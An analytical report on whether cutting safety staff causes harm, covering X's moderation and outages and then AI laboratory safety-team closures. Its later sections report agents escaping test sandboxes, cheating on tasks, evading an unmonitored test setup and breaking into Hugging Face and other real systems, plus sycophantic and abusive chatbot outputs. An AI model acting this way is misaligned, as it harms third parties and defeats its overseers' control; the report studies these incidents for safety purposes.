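In Hickey and colleagues' data, hate speech was already rising just before Musk took over and cut staff, so the cuts can't have caused that part of the increase. The researchers suggest that users expected Musk to relax moderation and began posting more hate speech before he took over. The cuts may still help explain why hate speech stayed high until at least May 2023, since a fully staffed team might have brought it back down. But it might also have stayed high because users had correctly guessed what Musk would allow.

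The increase also varied a lot by target. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42 percent and posts with homophobic slurs by about a third, while posts with a transphobic slur rose from 115 a week to 418. A shortage of reviewers would affect all three, so if it were the main cause, the increases should have been more alike. People were arguing bitterly about transgender issues in politics at the time, and in April 2023 X deleted a rule that protected transgender people from deliberate misgendering. The largest spike in the study came that same month, after conservatives boycotted the beer brand Bud Light for working with a transgender influencer. Leaving out the worst week reduces the overall increase in hateful posts only from 49 to 44 percent, so the boycott explains the spike but not most of the rise.

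### Posts made and posts seen

Musk said that hate speech had become less visible. On November 23, 2022, he posted a graph showing that views of it had fallen by a third from their level before the spike around the sale. His policy was to show hateful posts to fewer people instead of removing them, which the company called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Stray, who reviewed the evidence in April 2026, points out that both sides could be right, because outsiders mostly counted posts and Musk was counting views:

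views of hate speech = number of hateful posts × average views of each

If the number of hateful posts rose by 50 percent and their total views fell by a third, the average hateful post must have lost 56 percent of its audience (0.67 ÷ 1.50 = 0.44). This is possible because a platform controls how widely it shows a post. But X never explained how it produced the graph or what it counted as hate speech. Although X promised weekly updates, Stray could find only one more graph, from March 2023.

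Researchers could not see view counts from before the sale, so likes offer a rough check on whether hateful posts lost their audience. Among posts from 2023, those with more views generally had more likes (a correlation of 0.61). If hateful posts had lost more than half of their audience, likes per post should have fallen steeply, but Hickey and colleagues found that they rose by 13 percent. A study of antisemitic tweets that Stray cites found no change in likes and retweets per post. Likes are a less reliable guide because X changed who could see and like posts during this period, but the effect would have to be very large to hide a 56 percent fall in audience.

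The best outside support for X comes from Sprinklr, a company that analyses social media for businesses. X gave it a list of more than 300 slurs, and Sprinklr examined every public post from January and February 2023 that contained one. Posts it judged toxic got a third as many views as other posts containing slurs on the list. Stray treats this as apparently direct evidence that the policy was working. In July 2023, X said that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts as hateful and that these reached 81 percent fewer people than a "healthy" post.

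Neither figure comes with a comparison from before the sale. Hateful posts may always have had small audiences, because many come from obscure accounts and most people don't want to share them. In the Hickey data, a hateful post got 26 percent as many likes as an ordinary one before Musk bought the company (2.4 ÷ 9.3) and 27 percent afterwards. So Sprinklr's finding could be correct without showing that the new policy had any effect. Testing for an effect would require X to publish view counts for the same kinds of post in, say, September 2022 and September 2023.

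### Softer penalties, restored accounts and closed data

X mostly kept its definition of hate speech but changed how it treated people who posted it. Account suspensions for hateful conduct fell 98 percent, from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024, still the latest figure in Stray's April 2026 review. If suspensions had fallen in line with the 30 percent cut in staff, X would have suspended about 73,000 accounts. Even allowing for further job losses after May 2023, most of the fall must be due to policy.

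The company also announced an amnesty for banned users in November 2022. By the end of May 2023 it had restored 6,103 accounts that eSafety understood to be Australian, and the press reported a worldwide total above 62,000. Only 194 of the 6,103 had been suspended for hateful conduct. X did not monitor the restored accounts more closely than others, so they could have added to the work of a smaller staff.

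The United States held midterm elections less than two weeks after the sale, and some users left the platform in protest. The elections would have affected other platforms too, but none of these studies measured hate speech on another platform with the same method. An expert interviewed for Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025) considered the lack of a comparison group the main limitation of the study it covered. Without such a group, researchers can't use difference-in-differences to remove the effect of the elections.

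Some tests of enforcement after the sale also lack an earlier result for comparison. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 300 hateful posts to X in September 2023 and found 86 percent still online a week later, according to Stray. In the September 2022 sample, about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online after five months. The group chose its posts differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think enforcement had been strong before the cuts.

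X then made further research much harder. It cut off the academic data service while Hickey and colleagues were collecting posts, so their comparison sample for 2023 covers five minutes a day, down from 25 for most of 2022. Access to a large sample of posts now starts at $42,000 a month, so the Hickey study may be one of the last of its kind.

In December 2025, the European Union fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because of this loss of access. The fine was for three breaches of the law's transparency rules: X did not give researchers the required access to data, the design of its paid blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified, and its public archive of adverts was inadequate. It was not for failing to remove hate speech or other harmful posts, as people often assume, so it is not evidence that moderation got worse after the staff cuts. Wider access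 for researchers might eventually show whether it did.

### Pornographic adverts

Twitter has long allowed pornography in ordinary posts but banned it in adverts, and it kept that ban under its new owner. In *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) collected 34,606 adverts between July and December 2022 and checked two weeks later whether each was still online. Nearly 40 percent were sexual, and about 63 percent of those were no longer online, usually because Twitter had removed them, though some advertisers may have deleted their own.

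After the sale, the share of each day's adverts that disappeared rose from about 28 percent to about 44 percent, starting in mid-November. It should have fallen if losing staff had crippled enforcement. Enforcement may have improved, or there may have been more pornographic adverts to remove. Over the whole period, 81 percent of the removed adverts were sexual, and 63 percent of sexual adverts were removed. If both figures stayed the same throughout, the sexual share of all adverts would have had to rise from 36 to 57 percent to produce the increase. This is plausible, since spammers were creating new advertiser accounts during those months.

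The numbers are hard to reconcile with a large fall in enforcement, however. If Twitter's removal rate for sexual adverts had halved, such adverts would, on the same assumption, have had to make up more than 100 percent of the total. Twitter probably automated much of the removal, because most of the sexual adverts that survived followed the same crude template, a full stop followed by a string of pornographic keywords. Software that already recognises a template can keep removing adverts that match it for a while after its developers leave.

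The audit covers only the first two months after the sale, so it could not have detected a slower decline. Adverts with links to malicious websites did become more common from December. The researchers thought the amnesty for suspended accounts was the likely cause, but also suggested that Twitter might need more than two weeks to find such links.

### Images of child abuse

No platform relaxed its rules on child abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere. Musk called removing it "priority #1" in November 2022. If Twitter became worse at finding it, a deliberate policy change is unlikely to be the reason.

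Most platforms find known images with software such as PhotoDNA, which turns each uploaded picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified. No one has to judge the pictures, but engineers have to keep the software connected to every part of the site where people can upload them.

Twitter's detection of known child sexual abuse images apparently stopped working properly. Between March 12 and May 20, 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran PhotoDNA on images in about 100,000 tweets, without viewing the pictures, and found more than 40 that matched known abuse images, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls the failure an "apparent and now resolved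 regression". Twitter fixed it after the researchers reported it.

The observatory did not run the same test before the sale, so the 40 images don't show how much worse Twitter had become. Twitter's own figures, cited in eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, show that its proactive detection rate for child exploitation material fell from 90 to 75 percent in the three months after the sale. This rate is presumably the share of the material Twitter dealt with that it found before anyone reported it. If so, the share that others found first rose from 10 to 25 percent. The figures exclude material that nobody found.

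X told the regulator that the rate improved again during 2023. The Stanford researchers were still finding known images in May of that year, so the recovery either came later or was incomplete.

Staff losses are a credible cause because of their timing and who left. After the takeover, Twitter lost staff experienced with child sexual abuse material, according to a *New York Times* review summarised in NCJA's *Amid signs of progress child porn still persists on Twitter*. But it also stopped paying for some of its detection software, which could have had the same effect even if no staff had left. Both changes were probably part of the same effort to save money. Twitter's head of safety also said the material had been prevalent under the previous owners.

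Child exploitation material was still a problem on X in January 2026, when eSafety (2026) wrote to the company that it appeared "particularly systemic on X" and that the regulator had not found it as readily accessible on any other mainstream service. Sellers were advertising the material with combinations of innocent-looking hashtags, so ordinary users could come across it by accident. X acted against automated accounts in October 2025, which seems to have reduced the use of some hashtags but did not stop the trade. These adverts are separate from the failures of Grok, the AI chatbot built into X.

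The letter is weak evidence about the effect of the 2022 staff cuts. The regulator had not done a comparable search before the sale, and the sellers, the software and the staff had all changed over three years. The letter does show that if the cuts contributed to the problem, X had not undone their effect by then.

### Outages

Outages are not content violations, but a company can't easily hide them. NetBlocks, which monitors the internet from outside, counted at least four widespread Twitter outages in February 2023, more than five times the monthly average for 2022, when it counted nine in the whole year. The comparison is imperfect because reporters picked February for being a bad month, and the 2022 total probably includes an outage on December 28, after the first layoffs.

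Sriram (2023), reporting for Reuters, gives a fairer comparison from the same organisation. Twitter had six major outages in 2023 by early March, compared with three in the same period of 2022. With so few events, the doubling could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least six of the nine outages would fall in 2023 about a quarter of the time.

The details of the outages are more convincing evidence than their number. On February 8, many users could not tweet because a worker had deleted data from an internal service meant to prevent spam. Engineers took several hours to diagnose the problem and restore a backup. A week later, an engineer sent a change to a large share of users, skipping Twitter's earlier practice of testing changes on a small group first. Former employees told the *New York Times* that the company used to have people on hand to stop small faults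 from spreading, and that the people who knew the systems were gone.

The outage on March 6 broke links and images across the site, along with many of the company's internal tools. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reports that Twitter was replacing the system that gave outside programs access to its data, and had assigned only one site reliability engineer to the project. That engineer made a faulty configuration change. Twitter had fewer than 550 full-time engineers left and needed all morning to recover.

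These accounts fit the theory of lost knowledge well, since incidents took longer to diagnose and staff dropped precautions that their predecessors had learned to take. But there are other explanations. Musk blamed old and brittle code, and some remaining employees partly agreed. The company had also closed one of its three main data centres on December 24, 2022. Platformer's *New cracks emerge in Elon Musk's Twitter* cites measurements showing that the site had been getting slower since that month, especially at busy times such as the Super Bowl. The closure could explain slow pages and some of the outages, but not a deleted file or an untested change.

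Twitter was also rebuilding parts of its product quickly, as Meta was in 2026. Outsiders do not know how many changes Twitter made, so they cannot calculate its outages per change as they can for Meta.

### Reviewers and engineers

Where the rules stayed the same, most of the available measures got worse. The table leaves out adverts because a higher removal rate could mean either better enforcement or more abuse.

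| Measure | Ratio of after to before | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to answer a report about a tweet (eSafety) | 1.20 | Changes in what users reported |
| Median time to answer a report about a direct message (eSafety) | 1.75 | Changes in what users reported |
| Share of child exploitation material that Twitter did not find first (eSafety) | 2.5 | Cancelled detection software |
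| Major outages from January to early March (Sriram) | 2.0 | Closed data centre, old code, more changes |

The two largest ratios are for work that depends on engineers, and X cut its safety engineers by 80 percent. Reviewing tweets depends more on contractors, whose numbers fell much less, and the delay in reviews grew by only a fifth. Four measures with different units can't prove that losing engineers does more damage than losing reviewers, and most of the engineers who kept the site online were not safety staff. But the pattern is a reason to be wary of judging cuts by a firm's total headcount. If X had lost only its 279 safety engineers, it would have reported a cut of 7 percent, but it might have lost most of its ability to notice that an automatic safeguard had failed.

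Twitter could evidently still repair its image matching once someone pointed out the fault. The Stanford researchers found the fault by scanning tweets through the kind of data access that X has since restricted, so a similar failure today could go unnoticed outside the company for longer.

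## Safety team closures and incidents at AI laboratories

X cut its safety engineers by 80 percent in about seven months. AI laboratories have made smaller changes, usually by breaking up a safety team and moving its members to other jobs at the same company. They have also had too few serious incidents to compare rates before and after. But outsiders can check whether a change came before the incident people link to it, how long before, and whether the team's work could have prevented the harm.

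### Who left and who moved

| Date | Company and team | What happened to the people | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the last seven or so, having moved most of a team of about 30 to other work | Other staff still worked on responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most moved to generative AI products | It would keep investing in safe AI |
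| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Both leaders resigned and others moved to other teams | It was integrating the work more deeply into its research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | The leader resigned and other departments absorbed the team | It supported the leader's move to independent research |
| Around December 2025 | xAI, safety staff | Three people left | No public explanation |
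| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Seven people moved to other teams | It was a routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | The head left the post, but apparently nobody lost a job | It had not disbanded the team |

The only clear layoff in the table is Microsoft's, and Mission Alignment is the only OpenAI team with a firm headcount. The table leaves out most individual departures, including those of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

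OpenAI created Superalignment in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, he wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". The law professor Peter Salib quotes him in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a *Fortune* report that the team never got the promised computing power. If that is right, OpenAI had weakened the team before closing it in May 2024, and a comparison of incidents before and after that month would date the cut too late.

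Any closure of Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks, is even harder to date. The team's head stepped down in March 2025, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. The *Financial Times* described the July 2026 change in much the same way. By then Dylan Scandinaro headed the team, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that he left that post. Anyone comparing incident rates before and after the closure could therefore date it to March 2025 or July 2026, or accept OpenAI's view that there was no closure.

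OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably did little technical safety work, despite its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI set up the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. Closing the team may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it probably didn't leave a model untested.

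### How often an incident would follow a change by chance

OpenAI has changed its safety teams so often that an incident at almost any time would come soon after a change. If the 2025 change at Preparedness is counted, about 83 percent of the days between Superalignment's closure and the end of July 2026 fell within six months after a change to a safety team. Even if the changes had no effect, two incidents on random days would both fall within six months after a change about two-thirds of the time.

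The table below sets four incidents beside the changes that came nearest to them.

| Incident | Nearest changes | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | AGI Readiness closed; Preparedness work spread among teams | 6 months and 1 month before |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No announced cut at xAI | |
| Grok's sexualised images, from late December 2025 | Three safety staff left xAI | About the same time |
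| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mission Alignment closed; safety teams placed under a research executive; reported change at Preparedness | 5 months before, 1 day before and about 2 weeks after |

### A flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

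In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably rewarded flattery. It did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers thought the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good.

The decision to launch despite the testers' doubts fits the theory of lost authority, but OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that such testers had more influence before Superalignment closed. A surviving Superalignment team might have noticed the problem with the ratings, since Leike helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback. This is speculation, however, and the update came 11 months after the team closed, which is a long time for the closure to have its first effect.

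Neither AGI Readiness nor Preparedness would have had much reason to test for flattery. AGI Readiness, which closed six months before the update, studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Preparedness, where the 2025 change came a month before the update, worked on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Shorter testing is at least as plausible a cause. Obsolete cites a *Financial Times* report, published about two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson called its practices "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were unfair. With more time, the uneasy testers might have found out what was wrong, though not if they were looking for other problems. If a firm keeps its testers but gives them a tenth of the time, it has made a large cut to safety work that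 records of team closures won't show.

### Two failures at xAI

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code that gave the bot its instructions. For about 16 hours, Grok had been following old instructions that encouraged it to offend people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

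A test on a sample of hostile posts would probably have caught this before launch. The failure may therefore reflect a safety team that was too small, but not necessarily one that had been cut, since xAI had announced no cuts to its safety staff beforehand.

The sexualised images made by xAI's Grok are the strongest case in the record for a link between safety staff departures and harm. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in underwear or less. Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving. Preventing this kind of abuse is normally a product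 safety team's job.

But CNN's sources also said that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image tool. If he wanted fewer restrictions, a larger safety team might have been unable to impose them, and the three people may have left because they disagreed with him. X had also just made it much easier to edit other people's pictures with Grok. The company restricted the tool in January, so its remaining staff were evidently able to do so once managers wanted it. Company policy therefore explains more of this incident than the three departures do, although those three people might have warned of the problem sooner.

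### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests on isolated computers, without the safeguards it applies to released products. Some of the models got onto the internet, looked for the answers to their tests, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 AI agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

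Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the tests; those on call advise that the tests need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised software offline |
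| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet |
| July 10 | OpenAI tells staff that its safety teams will report to a new head of research and safety |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the *Financial Times* |

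The reported change at Preparedness came more than two weeks after the break-in, so it can't have been a cause. It might have been a response, or part of a reorganisation that OpenAI had already planned.

The July 10 announcement is a slightly better candidate. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. The announcement came too late to explain why staff let the tests continue on June 27 or restarted them on July 7. Losing their leader might have distracted safety staff during the nine days before OpenAI noticed the attack, but there is no evidence that it did.

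OpenAI's older safety team closures came early enough to have contributed to the incident. The company lists several causes. Two have more to do with people, but most concern the models, which had learned to cheat in training and kept trying when a task seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

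One was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

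OpenAI does not say why it left the tests unmonitored. It had people who could build the monitors, so a general shortage of expertise is unlikely. It has since committed much more computing power to monitoring, which suggests that the computing power required was one obstacle. A team responsible for safety across the company might have noticed the gap, but the gap existed while OpenAI still had its Preparedness team.

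The other cause was poor escalation. Staff noticed warning signs in late May, late June and early July, but OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Similarly, before the *Challenger* accident, NASA staff had the data on damaged seals, but nobody had assembled it. Losing experienced people might have made poor escalation more likely at OpenAI, but neither account identifies anyone whose absence mattered.

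Outside investigators have not examined that possibility in any depth. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three studied how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on July 7. Both periods exclude the first warning in May and most of the time OpenAI took to notice the attack.

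A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms for access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants more access, so that outside experts can run the models and analyse their training data to help explain the models' behaviour. To judge the effect of staffing, investigators would also need rosters, messages and interviews, like those that let the Chemical Safety Board trace the Texas City explosion to earlier budget cuts.

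### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had broadly similar incidents in the same months without closing a safety team, as far as outsiders know. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its attack, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems on three occasions, the earliest in April.

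Anthropic considers its incidents less alarming than OpenAI's. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the company had told the models that everything they saw was simulated. But one model continued after identifying its target as real.

There is no sign that Anthropic's safety teams had shrunk. Several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly in February 2026, and Anthropic has published no headcount that would show whether it replaced those it lost. In the spring, however, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security. Most of the reassigned teams had met their goals by early summer, so at least some of the extra staff were probably in place when the first break-in happened.

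The additional people doing protective work did not prevent the three incidents because they were working on other things. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and all three incidents happened in a partner's test environment.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Some tasks are badly made, so a model can pass them by cheating. Software flags suspect tasks and a person then decides what to do, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. When a team's workload doubles and its size stays the same, its capacity per task halves, as it would if the team lost half its staff.

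The company then ran an experiment close to removing a safeguard, training a model on 80 practice tasks that monitoring or quality checks had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several released Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic compared the same model with and without the bad tasks, which provides good evidence that checking practice tasks prevents harm. The comparison does not measure what would happen if the checkers left. Anthropic's spring audit flagged a little over 10 percent of its tasks, so a laboratory that stopped checking would train on a mixture of good and bad tasks and should see a weaker effect. It might also keep using software to find the worst tasks.

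### More searching and more reports

On July 22, 2026, the public record showed one recent break-in by OpenAI's models and none by Anthropic's. By July 30, it showed three by Anthropic's models. These three attacks had already happened, but neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed them.

Anthropic then widened its search, and by September it had covered 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The original search found one case for every 47,000 runs, and the wider one found one for every 120 million transcripts. Anthropic had searched the riskiest runs first, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models had become safer.

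More searching produces more incident reports, but the number depends heavily on where a company looks. A laboratory with a small safety team that knows which tests are dangerous could find most of its serious incidents. If the people who know this leave, the remaining staff may search far more records and find fewer incidents.

Companies can also raise their incident counts by reporting milder events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says these had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins. It published them as part of a plan to report on its models' behaviour more often. A count of Anthropic's disclosures would therefore rise in the autumn of 2026 even if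 Claude's behaviour had not changed.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations. This could soon lower the incident count again, because its models will have fewer chances to affect real websites during tests, whatever happens to its safety staff.

Public incident trackers can also skew the comparison by counting a safety team's closure as a hazard. The OECD's automated monitor classifies the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team as an AI hazard, in an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. If hazards in that tracker were compared before and after the closure, the later count would include the closure itself.

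### OpenAI's case for spreading out safety work

OpenAI has given much the same reason for its changes since 2024, that safety work belongs close to the research. After closing Superalignment, it said it was integrating the group into its wider research. In 2025 it spread preparedness work among teams but put the decisions under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year. By 2026 the research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Jain.

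Besides the usual benefits of embedding, this arrangement puts specialists in charge, and a biologist can judge biological risks better than a generalist can. However, OpenAI reportedly described the 2026 change, made ahead of selling shares to the public, as "streamlining". That description is a reason to expect lower costs or quicker decisions, but not necessarily safer models.

Critics reply that even with experts in each area, no single team now sees all the risks together (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI could answer that Jain does. But under the July reorganisation the safety teams report to an executive who is also responsible for research and so may have reasons to favour speed over safety in a dispute. Former employees had already complained about both problems. One told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed"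 that staff could not tell what the company had promised or who was doing it. Another said that Aleksander Mądry, an earlier head of Preparedness, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

When Superalignment closed, Salib made the broader accusation that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because its leaders could easily have moved to other well-paid AI work if they had thought so. The resignations are decent evidence that two well-informed people were worried, and Leike said publicly that he was. But Salib inferred the company's motives from the closure too quickly, without considering whether other teams could do the same research, as OpenAI said it planned.

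In the Hugging Face incident, information that one team had in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July, as critics would expect when safety work is scattered. But OpenAI still had a Preparedness team, so having a separate team was not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI responded by centralising part of the work. It is writing clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the alert on June 27, the tests might have stopped two weeks before the break-in. That might only have delayed the attack, because when OpenAI interrupted the tests in July, the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

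## What the studies predict for AI laboratories and how the prediction could be tested

Predictions about staff cuts at AI laboratories have to rely on studies of hospitals, factories, police forces and platforms, which apply better to some jobs than to others. Reviewing flagged conversations is a lot like moderating posts, and testing a model before release is somewhat like inspecting a factory. Research on dangers that no model has yet posed resembles nothing in those studies, so predictions about the effect of cutting it are the least certain.

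### Reviewing conversations and alerts

Laboratories employ people to check conversations that software has flagged as possible misuse and to respond to alerts about the laboratories' own agents. If a laboratory cuts these reviewers and changes nothing else, harm should increase within days or weeks and fall again if it rehires. Deaths in New York hospitals followed this pattern when nurses went on strike. Facebook's handling of posts about suicide also worsened when its reviewers were sent home, then recovered.

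The average increase will probably be modest if software ranks the cases well. In a simulation of Twitter, halving the number of reviewers raised exposure to hate speech by about 8 percent, because the remaining reviewers still saw the worst posts. But missing an alert about an agent breaking into another company's computers matters far more than missing a tweet, so a modest average increase could include a few very serious mistakes.

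The prediction would be in doubt if a laboratory cut a third of its reviewers without changing its software, and outsiders who checked a random sample of cases three months later found that reviews were no slower or less accurate. The outsiders would need a record of how busy the reviewers were before the cut. Without one, anyone could dismiss the result by saying that the team must have had spare capacity.

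### Testing products before launch

Cutting the people who test new models and features should let more flaws reach users, starting one or two releases later. The old team tested the products already released, so those should be no worse at first. For a laboratory that releases a model every few months, the first effects would appear within a year, though some flaws could take years to surface, as they did in the phones made in high-turnover weeks.

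Those phones were 10 percent more likely to fail, and safety inspections reduced injuries by 3 to 9 percent. A reasonable first guess is therefore that cutting safety staff would increase harmful flaws in AI models by about 10 percent. This is only a first guess, because factories keep their machine guards after the inspectors leave, whereas each new model needs testing again. The increase could also be much larger if a laboratory lost the only person who knew how to test for a particular danger.

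If a laboratory moves its testers into product teams without cutting any, its incident rate could rise or fall. The testers may catch problems earlier, but they may also lose the power to delay a launch.

Outsiders could check this prediction by running the same tests on every new model from several laboratories. If the number of serious flaws per release did not rise at a laboratory that cut its testers, relative to laboratories that kept theirs, that would be good evidence against the prediction. A single release without serious flaws would not be good evidence, because some models are easier to make safe than others.

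### Research on risks that have not yet occurred

Some safety researchers study dangers that are still mostly hypothetical, such as a model that deceives its developers for months. Closing their team probably makes a serious incident more likely in the long run. The evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, in which disasters followed cuts by three to ten years, but these investigations covered only organisations that had a disaster.

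There is also a decent argument that closing such a team does little harm. A laboratory can apply safety research published by universities and competitors, whereas a hospital can't use nursing done at another hospital. The argument is weaker for research that depends on access to the laboratory's own unreleased models, and it fails if every laboratory relies on the others to do the work.

A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that closing a safety team was harmless. Suppose a laboratory would have one catastrophe every ten years on average, and closing its safety team doubles that rate. The chance of five years without a catastrophe after the closure is then 37 percent, compared with 61 percent if the closure had no effect. Five such years would favour the view that the closure was harmless by odds of only about 5 to 3.

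A quicker check would be to look at the work the team used to do. After a closure, the laboratory's tests might fall behind what its models can do, and outside researchers might start finding dangerous abilities that the laboratory had missed. If the laboratory still found these abilities first as often as competitors that kept their teams, the closure probably did less damage than critics feared.

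### Faster change and automated safety work

A refinery operator's experience stays useful for decades, while knowledge of how one AI model misbehaves may be out of date within a year. Losing experienced staff could therefore do less harm at a laboratory than at a refinery. But a laboratory that replaces its main model several times a year has many more chances to drop a precaution, so the loss of safety margin that took years at Texas City might take months.

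Laboratories are also growing fast, so a safety team that stays the same size has less time for each task that agents do. Incidents would probably rise with the workload, and a comparison of the years before and after a team closure could easily attribute the whole increase to the closure. Dividing incidents by model runs helps, but a run by a more capable model can do more damage than one by its predecessor.

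AI already does part of the safety work, so the number of safety staff is a poorer guide to the level of protection. If software screens nearly every conversation, cutting some human reviewers may make little difference at first. The remaining reviewers mostly check the software, and if they are cut too, its mistakes can build up unnoticed. A laboratory might also monitor a model with a closely related one, which could miss the same problems the first model misses.

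### How many incidents a test would need

Even with perfect records, a laboratory has too few serious incidents to show a moderate effect. If incidents are independent, the number in a year roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Unless the average is very small, the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about one half whatever the average is, which makes it easy to compare two periods.

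The difference between two independent square roots has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71. To be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, known as 80 percent power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard deviations larger still. That makes 2.80 × 0.71 = 1.98. If a laboratory expects B incidents before the cut, and the cut multiplies the rate by R, then:

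√(R × B) − √B = 1.98

B = 3.92 / (√R − 1)²

The last column below applies the formula to a laboratory with five serious incidents a year before the cut.

| Rate ratio (R) | Incidents needed before | Incidents needed after | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 22 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 23 | 46 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 78 | 117 | 16 years |
| 1.2 | 430 | 520 | 86 years |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,810 | 330 years |

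The rate ratio for the nurse strikes was about 1.2. An effect that size would be serious for the people harmed, but nobody could detect it from one laboratory's incident log.

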